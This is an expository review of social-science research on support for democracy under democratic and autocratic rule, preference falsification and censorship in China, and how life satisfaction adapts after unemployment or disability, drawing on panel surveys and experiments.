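Years under a democracy that failed these tests generally added little or nothing to people's support for democracy. The standards were low, since a democracy could pass the growth test by avoiding a bad slump. This result counts against Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln's explanation that people simply get used to whatever government they have, because then even a badly run democracy should have gained some support compared with a dictatorship.

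Acemoglu and colleagues also report that autocracies don't gain support by doing well. In a 2022 draft, they took this as evidence against the common view that people in China don't demand democracy because the economy has grown so fast. But a person's years under each kind of government add up to the years since she turned six, so the equation can only compare each kind with a baseline, which in the later version is successful autocracy. The results therefore show that people who lived under successful and unsuccessful autocracies ended up with similar views of democracy, but not how living under either kind affects people's wish for a say in government.

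To check that democracy itself caused the effect, Acemoglu and colleagues ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Democracy in the ten years before a person's birth, which she couldn't have experienced, made no significant difference to her support for it. Years of living under democracy also didn't change attitudes unrelated to politics, such as whether people disliked neighbours of another race or religion. Only one of 24 such estimates was even marginally significant.

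The placebo tests that separated good years from bad ones gave less reassuring results. Of 432 estimates, 49 were statistically significant, when chance alone should produce about 22. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction doesn't explain the excess, but one possible reason is that tests on the same respondents tend to produce false positives together.

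Two other checks estimated the effect in different ways. One predicted a person's years of democracy from how democratic nearby countries with a similar political history had been, and gave a slightly larger effect. The other looked at immigrants who had moved to European democracies at age 12 or older, counted only the years of democracy in the countries they had left, and gave similar results.

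The effect was also about the same at every age. People seem to keep learning from democracy as adults, so a country's support for it can change without younger generations replacing older ones.

### Public opinion as a thermostat

A competing theory predicts that people want democracy more when they have less of it. It draws on the thermostatic model, which the political scientist Christopher Wlezien developed in 1995 to explain opinions about government policy. Suppose voters want the government to spend 100 on schools and it spends 80. They tell pollsters that it should spend more. If the government then raises spending to 110, they say it should spend less. They wanted 100 all along, just as a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on and off without changing its setting.

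Christopher Claassen, a political scientist at the University of Glasgow, tested whether support for democracy follows the same pattern in a 2020 article. Claassen (2023), in *In the Mood for Democracy?*, gives the corrected results. The data were 3,768 national results from 1,391 surveys, which Claassen combined into a yearly score for each of 135 countries, over as many as 30 years. Claassen calls this score democratic mood. The equation for one country is

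Δ*m*(*t*) = α + φ₁*m*(*t* − 1) + φ₂*m*(*t* − 2) + β₁Δ*d*(*t*) + β₂*d*(*t* − 1) + other factors + error,

where *m* is mood, *d* is the level of democracy as rated by the Varieties of Democracy project, and Δ means the change since the year before. The two φ terms allow for the fact that this year's mood depends on the mood of the last two years. β₁ is the immediate response to a change in democracy, and the thermostatic model predicts that it is negative. β₂ is the effect of how much democracy the country already had. If people slowly learn to value democracy, β₂ should be positive.

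Claassen found that when a country's democracy score rises by one standard deviation, its mood falls by about 6% of a standard deviation in the first year (β₁ = −0.061, standard error 0.024). The fall reaches about 9% within three years, and mood takes about ten years to recover. When the equation also allows for corruption, the fall is 11% and recovery takes 27 years. β₂ was positive in the first version of the equation, but its effect disappeared when Claassen allowed for corruption.

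The 2020 article gave β₁ as −0.058. Yue Hu, Yuehong Cassandra Tai and Frederick Solt found two errors in its data. In a Canadian survey, only half the sample had answered one of the questions, and Claassen had treated two rounds of an Asian survey differently. Correcting these errors changed the results very little.

Claassen's equation assumes that losing democracy raises support for it by exactly as much as gaining the same amount lowers it. But the estimated effect could come mostly from countries that became more democratic, and it would then be weak evidence of how people react to a loss.

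Claassen then split democracy into two parts. Changes in elections had no significant effect on public support for democracy. The whole effect came from changes in how far courts and legislatures check the executive, and in protections for individual and minority rights. These protections can stop a majority from getting its way, so people who resent them may want more collective control, or at least more for the majority they belong to. If support doesn't respond to changes in elections, the thermostat effect is poor evidence that people who lose a meaningful vote want it back.

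Venezuela shows how hard it is to settle the dispute with examples. Claassen describes support for democracy rising there as Hugo Chávez dismantled democratic institutions after the 1998 election, and calls this a classic thermostatic pattern. Acemoglu and colleagues say that support fell as democracy collapsed. The two studies used different collections of surveys, which may explain the disagreement.

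### Does the thermostat survive?

Researchers can only estimate a country's mood, and Tai, Hu and Solt (2022), in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, objected that Claassen had treated these estimates as exact. If a country's true score for 2004 could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, a fall of 0.06 in the estimate the next year might be only noise. Claassen's model also fills in years without surveys by assuming that mood changes smoothly, so some of the yearly changes are themselves estimates.

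Tai and colleagues allowed for this by using the whole range of plausible scores in Claassen's equations instead of the best estimate for each year. The thermostatic effect was no longer statistically significant. They then increased the number of national results by about a third, to 4,905, and still found no evidence for it. In a 2024 correction, they removed 19 surveys that had over-represented cities and fixed two other problems, but their conclusions did not change. The effect could still be real, because one as small as 0.06 could fail to show up in such noisy data.

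Hu, Tai and Solt (2024) did more to weaken the theory in *Revisiting the Evidence on Thermostatic Response to Democratic Change*. Claassen had to sort every answer into support for democracy or lack of it. For most questions, any answer above the middle of the scale counted as support. But when the Pew survey asked how important honest elections were, Claassen counted only "very important", not "somewhat important". Claassen also assumed that people who refused to answer, or said they didn't know, did not support democracy. In a dictatorship they might be afraid to say what they think, as Kuran's theory of preference falsification would suggest.

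Hu and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four reasonable ways of sorting the answers and four of handling missing ones. Claassen's combination produced a stronger thermostatic response than most of the others. More democracy led to significantly more support within three decades in 11 of the 16, and to a significant decline in none. The thermostatic response now looks doubtful, and slow learning looks somewhat better supported.

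Claassen thought a public swing back towards democracy would make it harder for elected leaders to dismantle it. But Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, count 25 countries where democracy has eroded under elected governments since 1990, and only four regained their original quality of democracy. Three of those recoveries are too recent to count as lasting. This doesn't refute the thermostat theory, since people may want democracy back and be unable to get it.

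### How slow learning and quick backlash could both be true

The two theories are about different periods of time, and Claassen's equation allows both to be true. A new democracy could go through some years of disappointment while each year of democracy also adds a little to people's support for it. By the time the disappointment wears off, these gains may have added up to a noticeable increase.

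The two research designs also detect different changes. Suppose that 60% of people in a country support democracy and that this falls to 57% the year after parliament strengthens the courts. If the change annoys old and young people equally, the gap between generations stays the same, so a study that compares generations within one country and year won't detect the fall. A study of yearly national averages will detect it, but may easily miss support rising by a fraction of a point a year as people learn from living in a democracy.

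If both effects are real, support for democracy should rise soon after people lose it, which would resemble reactance, and then weaken over decades. It is less clear whether it would weaken because individuals changed their minds or because new generations replaced them. Acemoglu and colleagues add up the years each person has lived in a democracy, so a woman who had 40 years of it before a coup still has 40 ten years later, while a child born after the coup has none. On this measure, support would fade mostly through cohort replacement, as la Boétie described. But Acemoglu and colleagues get similar results when earlier years count for less, and in that version the woman's support would fade too. Surveys of people who grew up under autocracy are a better test of this.

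None of these studies followed the same people before and after a change of government. Claassen suggested interviewing the same citizens repeatedly in a new democracy to see who turns against it.

### A wish for a say, or approval of the results?

People may tell researchers that they support democracy because they like its results, even if they don't want a say in decisions. Margaret, for example, might strongly support a residents' council at her care home because the food improved after it was set up, although she has never wanted to vote for its members. The finding that only successful democracies gain support suggests that many people are judging democracy by its results.

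If people cared only about results, though, successful dictatorships should build support for dictatorship, and Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that they do. They think people learn what democracy can deliver. In their data, people who had lived under successful democracies were also less likely to agree that democracies run the economy badly. If they are right, people may have wanted a say just as much all along and only changed their minds about what they would have to give up for it. In *Effective Government and Evaluations of Democracy*, Claassen and Magalhães (2021) note that bad government turns people against their leaders, but that it is less clear whether it also turns them against the system.

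People may also mean different things by "democracy." Tai and colleagues note that the usual questions don't show what people understand by the word or how much they would give up for it. Someone may sincerely support democracy and still vote for a leader who undermines it because that leader is from the party they prefer. According to PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?*, which reports a study by Natasha Wunsch, Marc Jacob and Laurenz Derksen, people with different ideas of democracy may not notice when it erodes.

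*Have Europeans Grown Tired of Democracy?* examined surveys from 18 established democracies between 1981 and 2018, and separated the effects of age, generation and period. Europeans still supported governing themselves, but the number of "democrats in name only" was growing in some countries, especially among the young.

The wording of a question can also affect the answers. Some people agree with almost any statement, and others give the answer that sounds respectable. *Measurement Error When Surveying Democratic Support* tests for both habits by surveying the same Finnish respondents twice and varying how the questions are worded.

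One question Acemoglu and colleagues used comes close to testing whether people want a say for its own sake. People were asked what they think of having experts, rather than the government, decide what is best for the country. Someone who cares only about good decisions might like this idea, since experts are supposed to make them. People who had lived longer under democracy were more likely to reject it, which is some evidence that they wanted a say as well as good results. But they might also have rejected it because they did not trust the experts to decide well.

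## Do people who live under autocracy stop wanting a say?

If Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln is right that people accept any political system more the longer they live under it, people in autocracies should slowly stop minding that they have no say. There is little evidence that they do. Her study with Matthias Schündeln could not separate the effects of democracy from those of dictatorship, and Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that even successful autocracies win people over. In announcing the study, Goethe University Frankfurt conceded that people sometimes turn against a system because economic hardship or reprisals can affect them more than habit does. That is sensible, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because a revolution can be attributed to hardship or reprisals, while a quiet population would seem to confirm the claim.

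Better evidence comes from people who lived under an autocracy for decades and could then speak freely about it.

### What communism left behind

Germany's division came close to being an experiment. For about forty years its people lived under two systems, and which one a family got depended mostly on where the Allies had drawn their lines in 1945. Living under an intrusive state might have turned East Germans against the state or taught them to rely on it. *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) compared East and West Germans after reunification. The surveys asked whether the state or the private sector should be most responsible for people's financial security, according to *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

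East Germans were more likely to choose the state, especially older ones, who had lived under communism longest. Their answers were moving towards those of West Germans, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the two groups would converge in one to two generations.

These answers show that people can get used to what a system provides, but they are weak evidence of whether people want to choose their government. Someone can want a generous state pension and also want to vote on how generous it should be. In 1997, East Germans who had joined the demonstrations and opposition movements of 1989 and 1990 still favored most kinds of state support more than West Germans did. They had taken risks to get a say, so favoring state support can hardly mean that they had stopped wanting one.

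In *Communist socialization and post-communist economic and political attitudes* (2014), the political scientists Pop-Eleches and Tucker measured attitudes toward democracy and capitalism separately. They used surveys of about 27,000 people in 14 formerly communist countries, carried out between 1990 and 2001. The questions on democracy included whether the country needed elections, parties and a parliament. The researchers also counted the years each person had lived under communism since the age of six.

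To separate the effect of time spent under communism from the effect of age, they relied partly on people of different ages who had lived under it for equally long. In a country that became communist in 1945, for example, a 55-year-old and a 75-year-old had both lived under communism for 45 years by 1990.

People who had lived under communism for longer supported democracy less. Thirty more years was associated with a drop of half a standard deviation, but when Pop-Eleches and Tucker compared only people in the same country and year, the drop shrank to roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. That would move a person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 42nd or 43rd. The drop is about 6% of a standard deviation per decade, close to the 4% that Acemoglu and colleagues found for a decade of democracy. So thirty years of one-party rule seems to have weakened support for democracy,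 but not by much.

In 13 of the 14 countries, people who had lived longer under communism were less likely to support democracy. In East Germany, they were less likely to support capitalism but no less likely to support democracy. East Germans seem to have got used to state provision without becoming less keen on elections. Pop-Eleches and Tucker suggest this may be because many East Germans could follow West German media, or because their country joined an existing democracy instead of building a new one.

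The kind of communism mattered too. Within countries, people supported democracy less the more years they had spent under hardline governments after Stalin, or under the later governments whose own officials had mostly stopped believing in the ideology. Years under reformist governments made almost no difference, and years under Stalinism made little. Pop-Eleches and Tucker speculate that Stalinism convinced some people and turned others against it, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

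It is less clear whether communism changed adults or only shaped children. In the 2014 paper, years lived under communism between the ages of 6 and 17 reduced support for democracy, while years lived under it as an adult had no effect within countries. But in their later book, *Communism's Shadow*, Pop-Eleches and Tucker conclude that people adopted views in line with communist ideology the longer they lived through it, "especially as adults." They said the same about democracy in ZOiS's interview *Meet the Authors*. If the 2014 result is right, communism raised people who had never much wanted a say, as la Boétie said of the children of the conquered, whereas if the book is right, some adults changed their minds. Even then, most of the people surveyed in the 1990s had never had a say to lose, because few had been adults under an elected government before communism.

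### Answers people are afraid to give

Pollsters in a dictatorship can't assume that people will speak freely, so they sometimes use a list experiment, which lets people give a sensitive answer without revealing it. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 internet users in China in the spring of 2018. They asked one group how many of these they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Another group got the same list with the central government added. Respondents gave only the number, without saying which ones they trusted.

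The difference between the two averages gives the share who trust the government. If the first group trusted 2.00 things on average and the second trusted 2.77, then 77% of the second group must trust the government, although nobody knows which 77%.

When Nicholson and Huang asked people in China directly, 90.4% said they trusted the central government. In a list experiment, which hides each person's answer, the estimate was 76.7%. For local government, trust was 72.3% by direct question and 67% by list experiment. They also asked about China's decision a few weeks earlier to remove presidential term limits. Of those who took a side when asked directly, 59.6% supported the decision. The list experiment's estimate was about 37%, though it was too imprecise to rule out majority support.

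The gap was widest on whether the country's leader should ever have to step down, the question closest to collective control. That fits the idea that people hide their wish for a say more than other complaints. But people can oppose a presidency without term limits and still not want to vote for the president, and the survey did not ask about voting.

Fear is probably not the only reason people overstate their trust. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did. So some may have been polite rather than afraid, like the care-home residents who didn't want to seem ungrateful. In other list experiments on trust in China's leaders or central government, the estimated exaggeration ranged from 4 to 28 percentage points.

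Surveys in autocracies exaggerate how content people are, but some of that contentment is real. Most Chinese respondents seem to trust their central government even when they can answer in secret. But people can trust a government and still want a say in it, just as a patient may trust her doctor and still want to be asked before the doctor changes her pills. List experiments, like other ways of asking in private, also can't detect whether people have adapted their preferences to what they can get.

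### How a hidden wish can become a crowd

In Kuran's model, hidden wishes can produce a sudden uprising. Suppose ten neighbours all privately want free elections, but each will protest only after seeing enough other people do it. Two of them need to see one other person in the street, the third needs to see two, the fourth three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to see nine. Nobody will go first, so the street stays empty. Then one of the first two stops being afraid and goes out alone. The second neighbour joins, then the third, and eventually all ten are in the street because one person lost their fear, even though all of them wanted free elections from the start.

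A large protest is better evidence that people secretly wanted a say than silence is that they were content. But once the opposition is winning, joining it becomes the safe choice, so some of the last people to arrive may only be pretending to support it. Others may have sincerely accepted the regime until shortly before, if Laurin and colleagues are right that acceptance depends on how permanent a regime looks. Telling these explanations apart would require private answers from the same people before and after the uprising, and dictatorships seldom let anyone collect them.

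### Places that have lost a say since 2020

Hong Kong and Tunisia offer a more direct test, because their people had some political voice and recently lost much of it. China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020. In August, the Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute's first survey since the law found that nearly 60% of people opposed it, up from about 57% in June. According to the Taipei Times (2020), a growing majority supported the pro-democracy movement's goals, although only 44% backed the protest movement. Demonstrations had become much smaller, partly because of the law and COVID-19 restrictions, even though slightly more people said they wanted democracy. The changes in opinion were small, however, and the institute surveyed different people each time.

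The government also postponed that year's legislative election, and some pro-democracy legislators later lost their seats. NDI, the American democracy organisation that published *Slow Fade*, commissioned an anonymous online survey that asked whether Hong Kong, Beijing or both should make decisions for Hong Kong. This is unusually close to asking whether people want control, and respondents were split.

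*Social Movement Participation and Change in Citizenship Beliefs* (2025), a conference paper that tracked young people in Hong Kong for four years, comes closest to showing how individuals changed. They came to care much less about what a good citizen is supposed to do, including both traditional duties and newer, more activist ones. Those who had supported activist values came to endorse every kind of citizenship norm less, while those who had always seen citizenship as a duty changed little. The decline was fastest among young people who were already disengaged. The paper describes this as political disillusionment.

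Disillusionment sounds more like resignation than like an adaptive preference. A student who no longer thinks that good citizens should vote may think voting is pointless when the government has changed the rules to limit the opposition, but she could still want an election that mattered. Fear may also have affected the answers. In a survey of Hong Kong after the security law, *Understanding Avoidance of Political Discussions in an Autocratizing Society* found that pro-democracy citizens were more likely than others to see legal and social risks and to feel frustrated by the political environment. The people most likely to want a say therefore had the most reason to keep quiet about it. Any who emigrated would be hard to survey.

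In Tunisia, President Kais Saied seized power from the elected parliament in July 2021, after about a decade of democracy. Arab Reform Initiative's *Tunisian Youth Perceptions of Authoritarian Restoration*, based on six focus groups with 41 people in 2023, reports that support for democracy was withering among young adults. But Souilmi (2023), in *A tale of two exceptions*, studied a rural community where 80% had voted yes in a referendum on Saied's changes, and found that people had voted for a strong president without giving up on democracy, and that their approval of him was conditional. Neither study measured the same people's views before the coup, and both came within about two years of it, which is too early to show whether the wish for a say lasts.

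### When the people who remember die

La Boétie thought a nation could lose its love of liberty through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people take their place. The effect can be calculated for a hypothetical country. Suppose the country loses self-rule, adulthood lasts 60 years, and there are equal numbers of adults at every age. Suppose also that 80% of adults who remember self-rule want it back, that 40% of those who reach adulthood afterwards want it, and that nobody changes their mind.

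Each year, one sixtieth of the adults die and newcomers take their place. After *t* years, the share of adults who want self-rule is

*D*(*t*) = 80% × (1 − *t*/60) + 40% × (*t*/60).

After 30 years, half the adults are newcomers, so total demand is the average of 80% and 40%, or 60%. Demand falls by two thirds of a percentage point a year, too slowly for a pollster to notice from one survey to the next.

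Newcomers also learn from their parents. Germans born in the 1990s never lived under communism, but those with parents from the East tended to favor state support for families and old people more than those with Western parents did. If parents passed on half the difference in the example, 60% of newcomers would want self-rule.

| Years since the loss | Adults who remember self-rule | Adults who want it, if 40% of newcomers do | Adults who want it, if 60% of newcomers do |
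|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 15 | 75% | 70% | 75% |
| 30 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 45 | 25% | 50% | 65% |
| 60 | 0% | 40% | 60% |

A survey finding in year 30 that 60% of people wanted self-rule would not by itself show why demand had fallen. If everyone's wish had weakened equally, old and young people would give similar answers. If the fall came entirely from cohort replacement, as older people died and younger people who wanted self-rule less took their place, 80% of the old and 40% of the young would want it. Researchers could also follow the same people over time, and each person's answer would stay the same if cohort replacement were the only cause.

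Between 2002 and 2017, the gap between East and West Germans over state support for the unemployed narrowed by almost 7 percentage points, mostly because younger people replaced older ones. Among people who answered the same survey throughout, it narrowed by only half a point, though individuals had changed more between 1997 and 2002. The evidence concerns state support rather than a say in government, and the change happened as people gained democracy, but the same process could also change attitudes when people lose it.

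In a real population, unlike the example, emigration could speed up the decline, since people who badly want self-rule have the most reason to leave. A country with many children would also replace its older generation faster. The 40% is the most doubtful figure, because it rests on the assumption that newcomers' lack of interest is fixed, when they may simply not know what having a say is like.

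### Handing back what people never had

Chinese students who have grown up with internet censorship are newcomers of this kind. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. Nearly a fifth already used tools to get around the censorship, so the experiment covered only the rest, who presumably wanted uncensored news less. Some of these students, chosen at random, got a free 18-month subscription to a fast tool for visiting blocked websites. Chen and Yang also encouraged some students with free access, and some without it for comparison, to read foreign news during the first four months.

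Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who received it activated the tool, although 86% of those who got a free video-streaming account in the same way used it within a week. Students who regularly used the tool went to Google, YouTube and Facebook, and fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

The encouragement began with two months of newsletters that told students about foreign news sites and explained that these covered sensitive events differently from Chinese media. The newsletters had little effect. For the next two months, students could win $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding the answer on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. They started reading the paper and continued for more than a year after the quizzes stopped. They read more in weeks when it covered events that Chinese media had censored. When the free subscription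 ran out, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it, while under 1% of the students without access bought one.

Some of that money was probably for Google or entertainment, since about a fifth of the students given access without encouragement also planned to keep some way around the censorship. But the encouraged students became willing to pay more for uncensored access and more trusting of foreign news.

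Chen and Yang doubt that fear explains the students' earlier lack of interest, because $2.50 is too little to overcome a real fear of the government. In a list experiment at the start, 69.7% of students did not completely trust the central government, almost the same as the 68.9% who said so when asked directly. However, students at elite universities may be bolder than the general public, and a quarter of the participants dropped out before the final survey. Chen and Yang think the students lacked interest mainly because they underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news, but can't rule out that four months of quizzes built a habit.

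The students' indifference to uncensored news didn't last once they had tried it. They had never had it before, however, so the experiment shows that a desire can be created, but it is weaker evidence about whether a lost desire can return. Access without encouragement did not create the desire. David Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." This makes it harder to know what it means when people ignore an offer of control. If a care home puts up a notice saying that residents may now plan the menus, and nobody comes forward, the manager can't conclude that nobody would enjoy it.

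Choosing what to read is also a much smaller thing than having a say in government. But the encouraged students trusted the central government less than students who had not been exposed to foreign news. They were also more likely to think that China's political system needed fundamental change, and thought it more important to live in a democracy. So their wish for collective control seems to have grown along with their knowledge. They were no more likely to protest or to vote for representatives in the local People's Congress. But about 21% of the other students planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among the encouraged students. If they leave, later surveys of Beijing's graduates will include fewer people who want a say.

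## Do people recover their well-being after losing work or physical independence?

Chen and Yang followed their students for about a year and a half. Household panel surveys in Germany and Britain have interviewed the same people every year for far longer, including many who lost a job or became disabled during that time. The interviewers asked how satisfied people were with their lives, not whether they wanted control. People whose satisfaction recovers may seem to have got over their loss, so it matters how often that happens and whether they have stopped minding.

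Many psychologists once expected people to recover from almost anything. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared life to a treadmill, arguing that people get used to new circumstances and end up about as happy as they were before. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation. According to set-point theories, each person also has a usual level of happiness, which depends largely on personality.

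The best-known evidence was a 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims. The paralysed people were significantly less satisfied than the comparison group, and the winners scored higher, though that difference could have been chance. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) points out that the study found neither that winners end up no happier than anyone else nor that paralysed people end up no less happy, though people often cite it as proof of both. The samples were tiny, and nobody had questioned the participants before their accident or win. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) adds that outgoing people may be more likely to do the things that cause spinal injuries. If so, accident victims may have started out happier than average and lost more than the comparison suggests.

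### Following the same people

Since 1984 the German Socio-Economic Panel has asked its members every year how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). Researchers can therefore compare the same people's answers before and after they lose their jobs. Comparing people with and without jobs would exaggerate the harm of unemployment, because unhappy people are more likely to become unemployed.

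Clark and colleagues used twenty years of these answers, more than 130,000 in all, from West Germans aged 16 to 60. For person *i* in year *t*, they estimated

LS(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + β*X*(*i*, *t*) + θ₀*U*₀ + θ₁*U*₁ + … + θ₅*U*₅ + error.

LS is life satisfaction, *a*(*i*) is the person's own usual level, and *X* stands for other circumstances, such as health and household income. *U*₀ is 1 if the person has been unemployed for less than a year and 0 otherwise, *U*₁ is 1 if it has been one to two years, and so on up to *U*₅ for five years or more. The θs should all be about equally negative if people never get used to unemployment, and the later θs should be close to zero if they get used to it completely.

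Suppose a man named Karl usually answers 7 when he has a job and drops to 6 in his first year without one. If he answers 6.1 in his fourth year, he has hardly adapted, while 6.9 would mean that he has nearly recovered. His neighbour's answers make no difference, because the equation compares Karl only with himself. If he finds a job, all his *U* variables go back to zero, so that the pleasure of being back at work isn't mistaken for getting used to unemployment.

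### Losing a job

*Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark, Georgellis and Diener, 2004) was the first large test of the set-point idea on unemployment. It used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people from the same German panel. On average, life satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs and then partly recovered, but it did not return to its earlier level even after they found work again. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to a new spell. *Does it Really Feel the Same?* (Luhmann and Eid, 2009) found that satisfaction generally fell further with repeated unemployment.

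In their 2008 paper, Clark and colleagues compared unemployment with other events. Their estimates for men are below, in points on the 0 to 10 scale. A dagger marks estimates too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Event | Year before | First year | Second year | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −0.27 | −0.76 | −0.78 | −0.52 |
| Layoff | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0.06† |
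| Death of wife | −0.14† | −1.02 | −0.21† | 0.31 |
| Divorce | −0.49 | −0.07† | 0.14† | 0.56 |
| Marriage | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.12 | −0.08† |

Clark and colleagues found that men's satisfaction fell most when their wives died, but they recovered most of the loss within about two years. Unemployment was the only event to which the men showed little sign of adapting.

The unemployment figures understate the drop in satisfaction from losing a job, because they compare unemployed people with people outside the labour force, such as students and homemakers. Men were 0.23 points more satisfied in work than outside the labour force, so their satisfaction fell by about one point in the first year after going from a job to unemployment. This was more than the 0.82-point drop after a major health problem. Women's satisfaction fell by about 0.55 points when they went from a job to unemployment.

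Men recovered from a layoff in two or three years. The layoff estimate accounts for whether people currently have work, so it measures the lasting effect of being dismissed rather than the effect of still being jobless. People apparently get over the dismissal but not the joblessness. A widower's loss, though terrible, has already happened, while an unemployed man may keep being turned down for jobs.

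There is much less evidence on unemployment lasting five years or more, with 70 observations for men and 33 for women. The women's estimate is −0.15, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.4, so these women might have recovered completely or not at all. Selection could also bias the figures in either direction, since people who hated unemployment most may have taken any job they could find, while very unhappy people may have found it harder to get hired.

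Andrew Clark and Yannis Georgellis then repeated the test on eighteen years of British data in *Back to baseline in Britain* (2013). They found rapid and complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood and the birth of a child, but not to unemployment. The pattern was much the same when they replaced the satisfaction question with a twelve-item scale of psychological functioning, so it is not limited to German data or to one survey question.

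*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of 188 publications covering 65,911 people and eight events, including unemployment, reemployment, bereavement and divorce. It analysed people's day-to-day feelings separately from their judgements of their lives. Most events affected the judgements more strongly and consistently, so an unemployed person can feel fine from day to day and still think their life is going badly.

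### Losing physical independence

Researchers disagree much more about disability. Oswald and Powdthavee used the British Household Panel Survey from 1996 to 2004 and counted people as disabled only if they were unable to work. They called them moderately disabled if they could still do housework, climb stairs, dress themselves and walk for ten minutes, and severely disabled if they were unable to do one or more of these. On a scale from 1 to 7, people without a disability averaged 5.28, the moderately disabled 4.69 and the severely disabled 4.05.

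Sixty-one people gave at least five years of answers around the start of a disability. Their satisfaction was about 4.8 in the two years before the disability, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later, so they regained roughly a third of what they had lost. Among a handful of people disabled by accidents, satisfaction fell by nearly two points and later rose by slightly more than half that amount.

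For their full sample, Oswald and Powdthavee estimated the effect of a disability on well-being, both immediately and for people who had also been disabled for the previous three years. In moderate cases the effect shrank from −0.41 to about −0.20, so people recovered roughly half of the loss. In severe cases it shrank from −0.60 to about −0.41, so they recovered about a third.

In the same year the psychologist Richard Lucas, who had worked on the unemployment studies, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same two surveys. He followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 Britons for a somewhat shorter time. Their happiness fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little.

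Oswald and Powdthavee could not fully explain their disagreement with Lucas, but they suspected the statistical method. Their fixed-effects equation, like the one for unemployment, compares each person only with himself or herself. Lucas's method was closer to a random-effects equation, which also uses differences between people. Suppose Anna usually answers 6, drops to 5 when she becomes disabled and then climbs to 5.5, recovering half her loss. Ben has been disabled for years and answers 4, but he was always gloomier than Anna. If a researcher compares Anna in her first year with Ben, the effect of disability seems to get worse with time. When Oswald and Powdthavee tried random effects, the recovery vanished, and the effect of severe disability grew from −0.96 to −1.06.

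The fixed-effects result is more convincing here because people who later became disabled were already less satisfied than average. But many people fall ill gradually, so their satisfaction may have dropped before they counted as disabled. Using those years as the baseline would make a partial recovery look more complete than it is. Lucas's baseline is more credible because he had years of earlier answers for most of his participants.

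Later findings are still mixed. Pagán-Rodríguez (2011), in *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, used fixed-effects models on the German panel and found that disabled men of working age eventually returned to their earlier satisfaction. Stockel (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, studied 9,543 people in a newer British survey who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their satisfaction fell sharply and then partly recovered, and the amounts varied a lot with severity. Among people in that survey whose disability was both lasting and severe, satisfaction was still 0.7 to 1.3 points lower on a seven-point scale seven years later.

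Severity and personality probably each explain part of the disagreement. Boyce and Wood found in *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* that agreeable people recovered faster and more completely than others. An average recovery of a third could include some people who recover fully and others who never do.

People may also rate their satisfaction by a different standard after a loss. Oswald and Powdthavee imagine a disabled person thinking, "I guess I am a happy 7, bearing in mind that I am disabled." They doubt that this explains the recovery, because people who had been disabled for a long time still scored lower, but so would people who had only partly adjusted their standard. Their better argument is that a questionnaire on psychological distress also showed a recovery. In Stockel's study, people's satisfaction recovered more than their rating of their own health, so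 they hadn't simply become more cheerful about everything.

### Is it the loss of control that hurts?

Unemployed people lose income, some control, and a respectable answer when asked what they do. Clark and colleagues accounted for household income, but the pattern was the same when they left out income and health. People lose control because they can no longer earn a living by their own efforts, and someone who sends off fifty applications and gets nothing learns that what he does makes no difference.

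Retirement helps to separate the effects of these losses. An unemployed man who retires still has no job and no more power to get one, and his days may hardly change. Retiring should therefore not help him much if he was unhappy because he had too little to do or decide. It should help a great deal if he was unhappy because people expect a man of his age to have a job, since nobody expects that of a pensioner.

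*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that unemployed people in a German panel survey became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retired. According to Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), which quotes the journalist Catherine Rampell, the gain was about 0.3 points on a 0 to 10 scale, while people who retired from a job had no such gain. Hetschko and colleagues explain this by identity, arguing that unemployed people suffer from breaking the norm that able-bodied adults work, and that retirement releases them from it.

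Two further results, from a poster on the study, support Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb. The gain was larger for men, who presumably face more pressure to work. It was also larger for people whose retirement was caused by an outside event rather than their own decision. They present this second result as evidence that retirement caused the gain, since people who choose when to retire may do so because they already feel better. The result also counts against control as the explanation, because people with less say over retiring gained more.

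Even so, the study does not rule out control as an explanation. People on unemployment benefits usually have to look for work, keep appointments and accept suitable jobs, while pensioners do not. Retirement may therefore give people more control over their days, even if they spend them the same way. A pension is also more secure than a benefit that an official can cut.

It is also unclear how much of the harm lost identity explains. Writing for VoxEU, an economics website, Hetschko and colleagues said that retirement returned people to the level of satisfaction they had before their last spell of unemployment, so lost identity seemed to account for most of the long-term psychological cost. In their poster, they claimed only that it explains the cost "at least to some extent." The more cautious version seems right. A gain of 0.3 is less than half of what men lost in Clark's estimates, though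 people close to retirement may have lost less to begin with, or may never have recovered from earlier spells.

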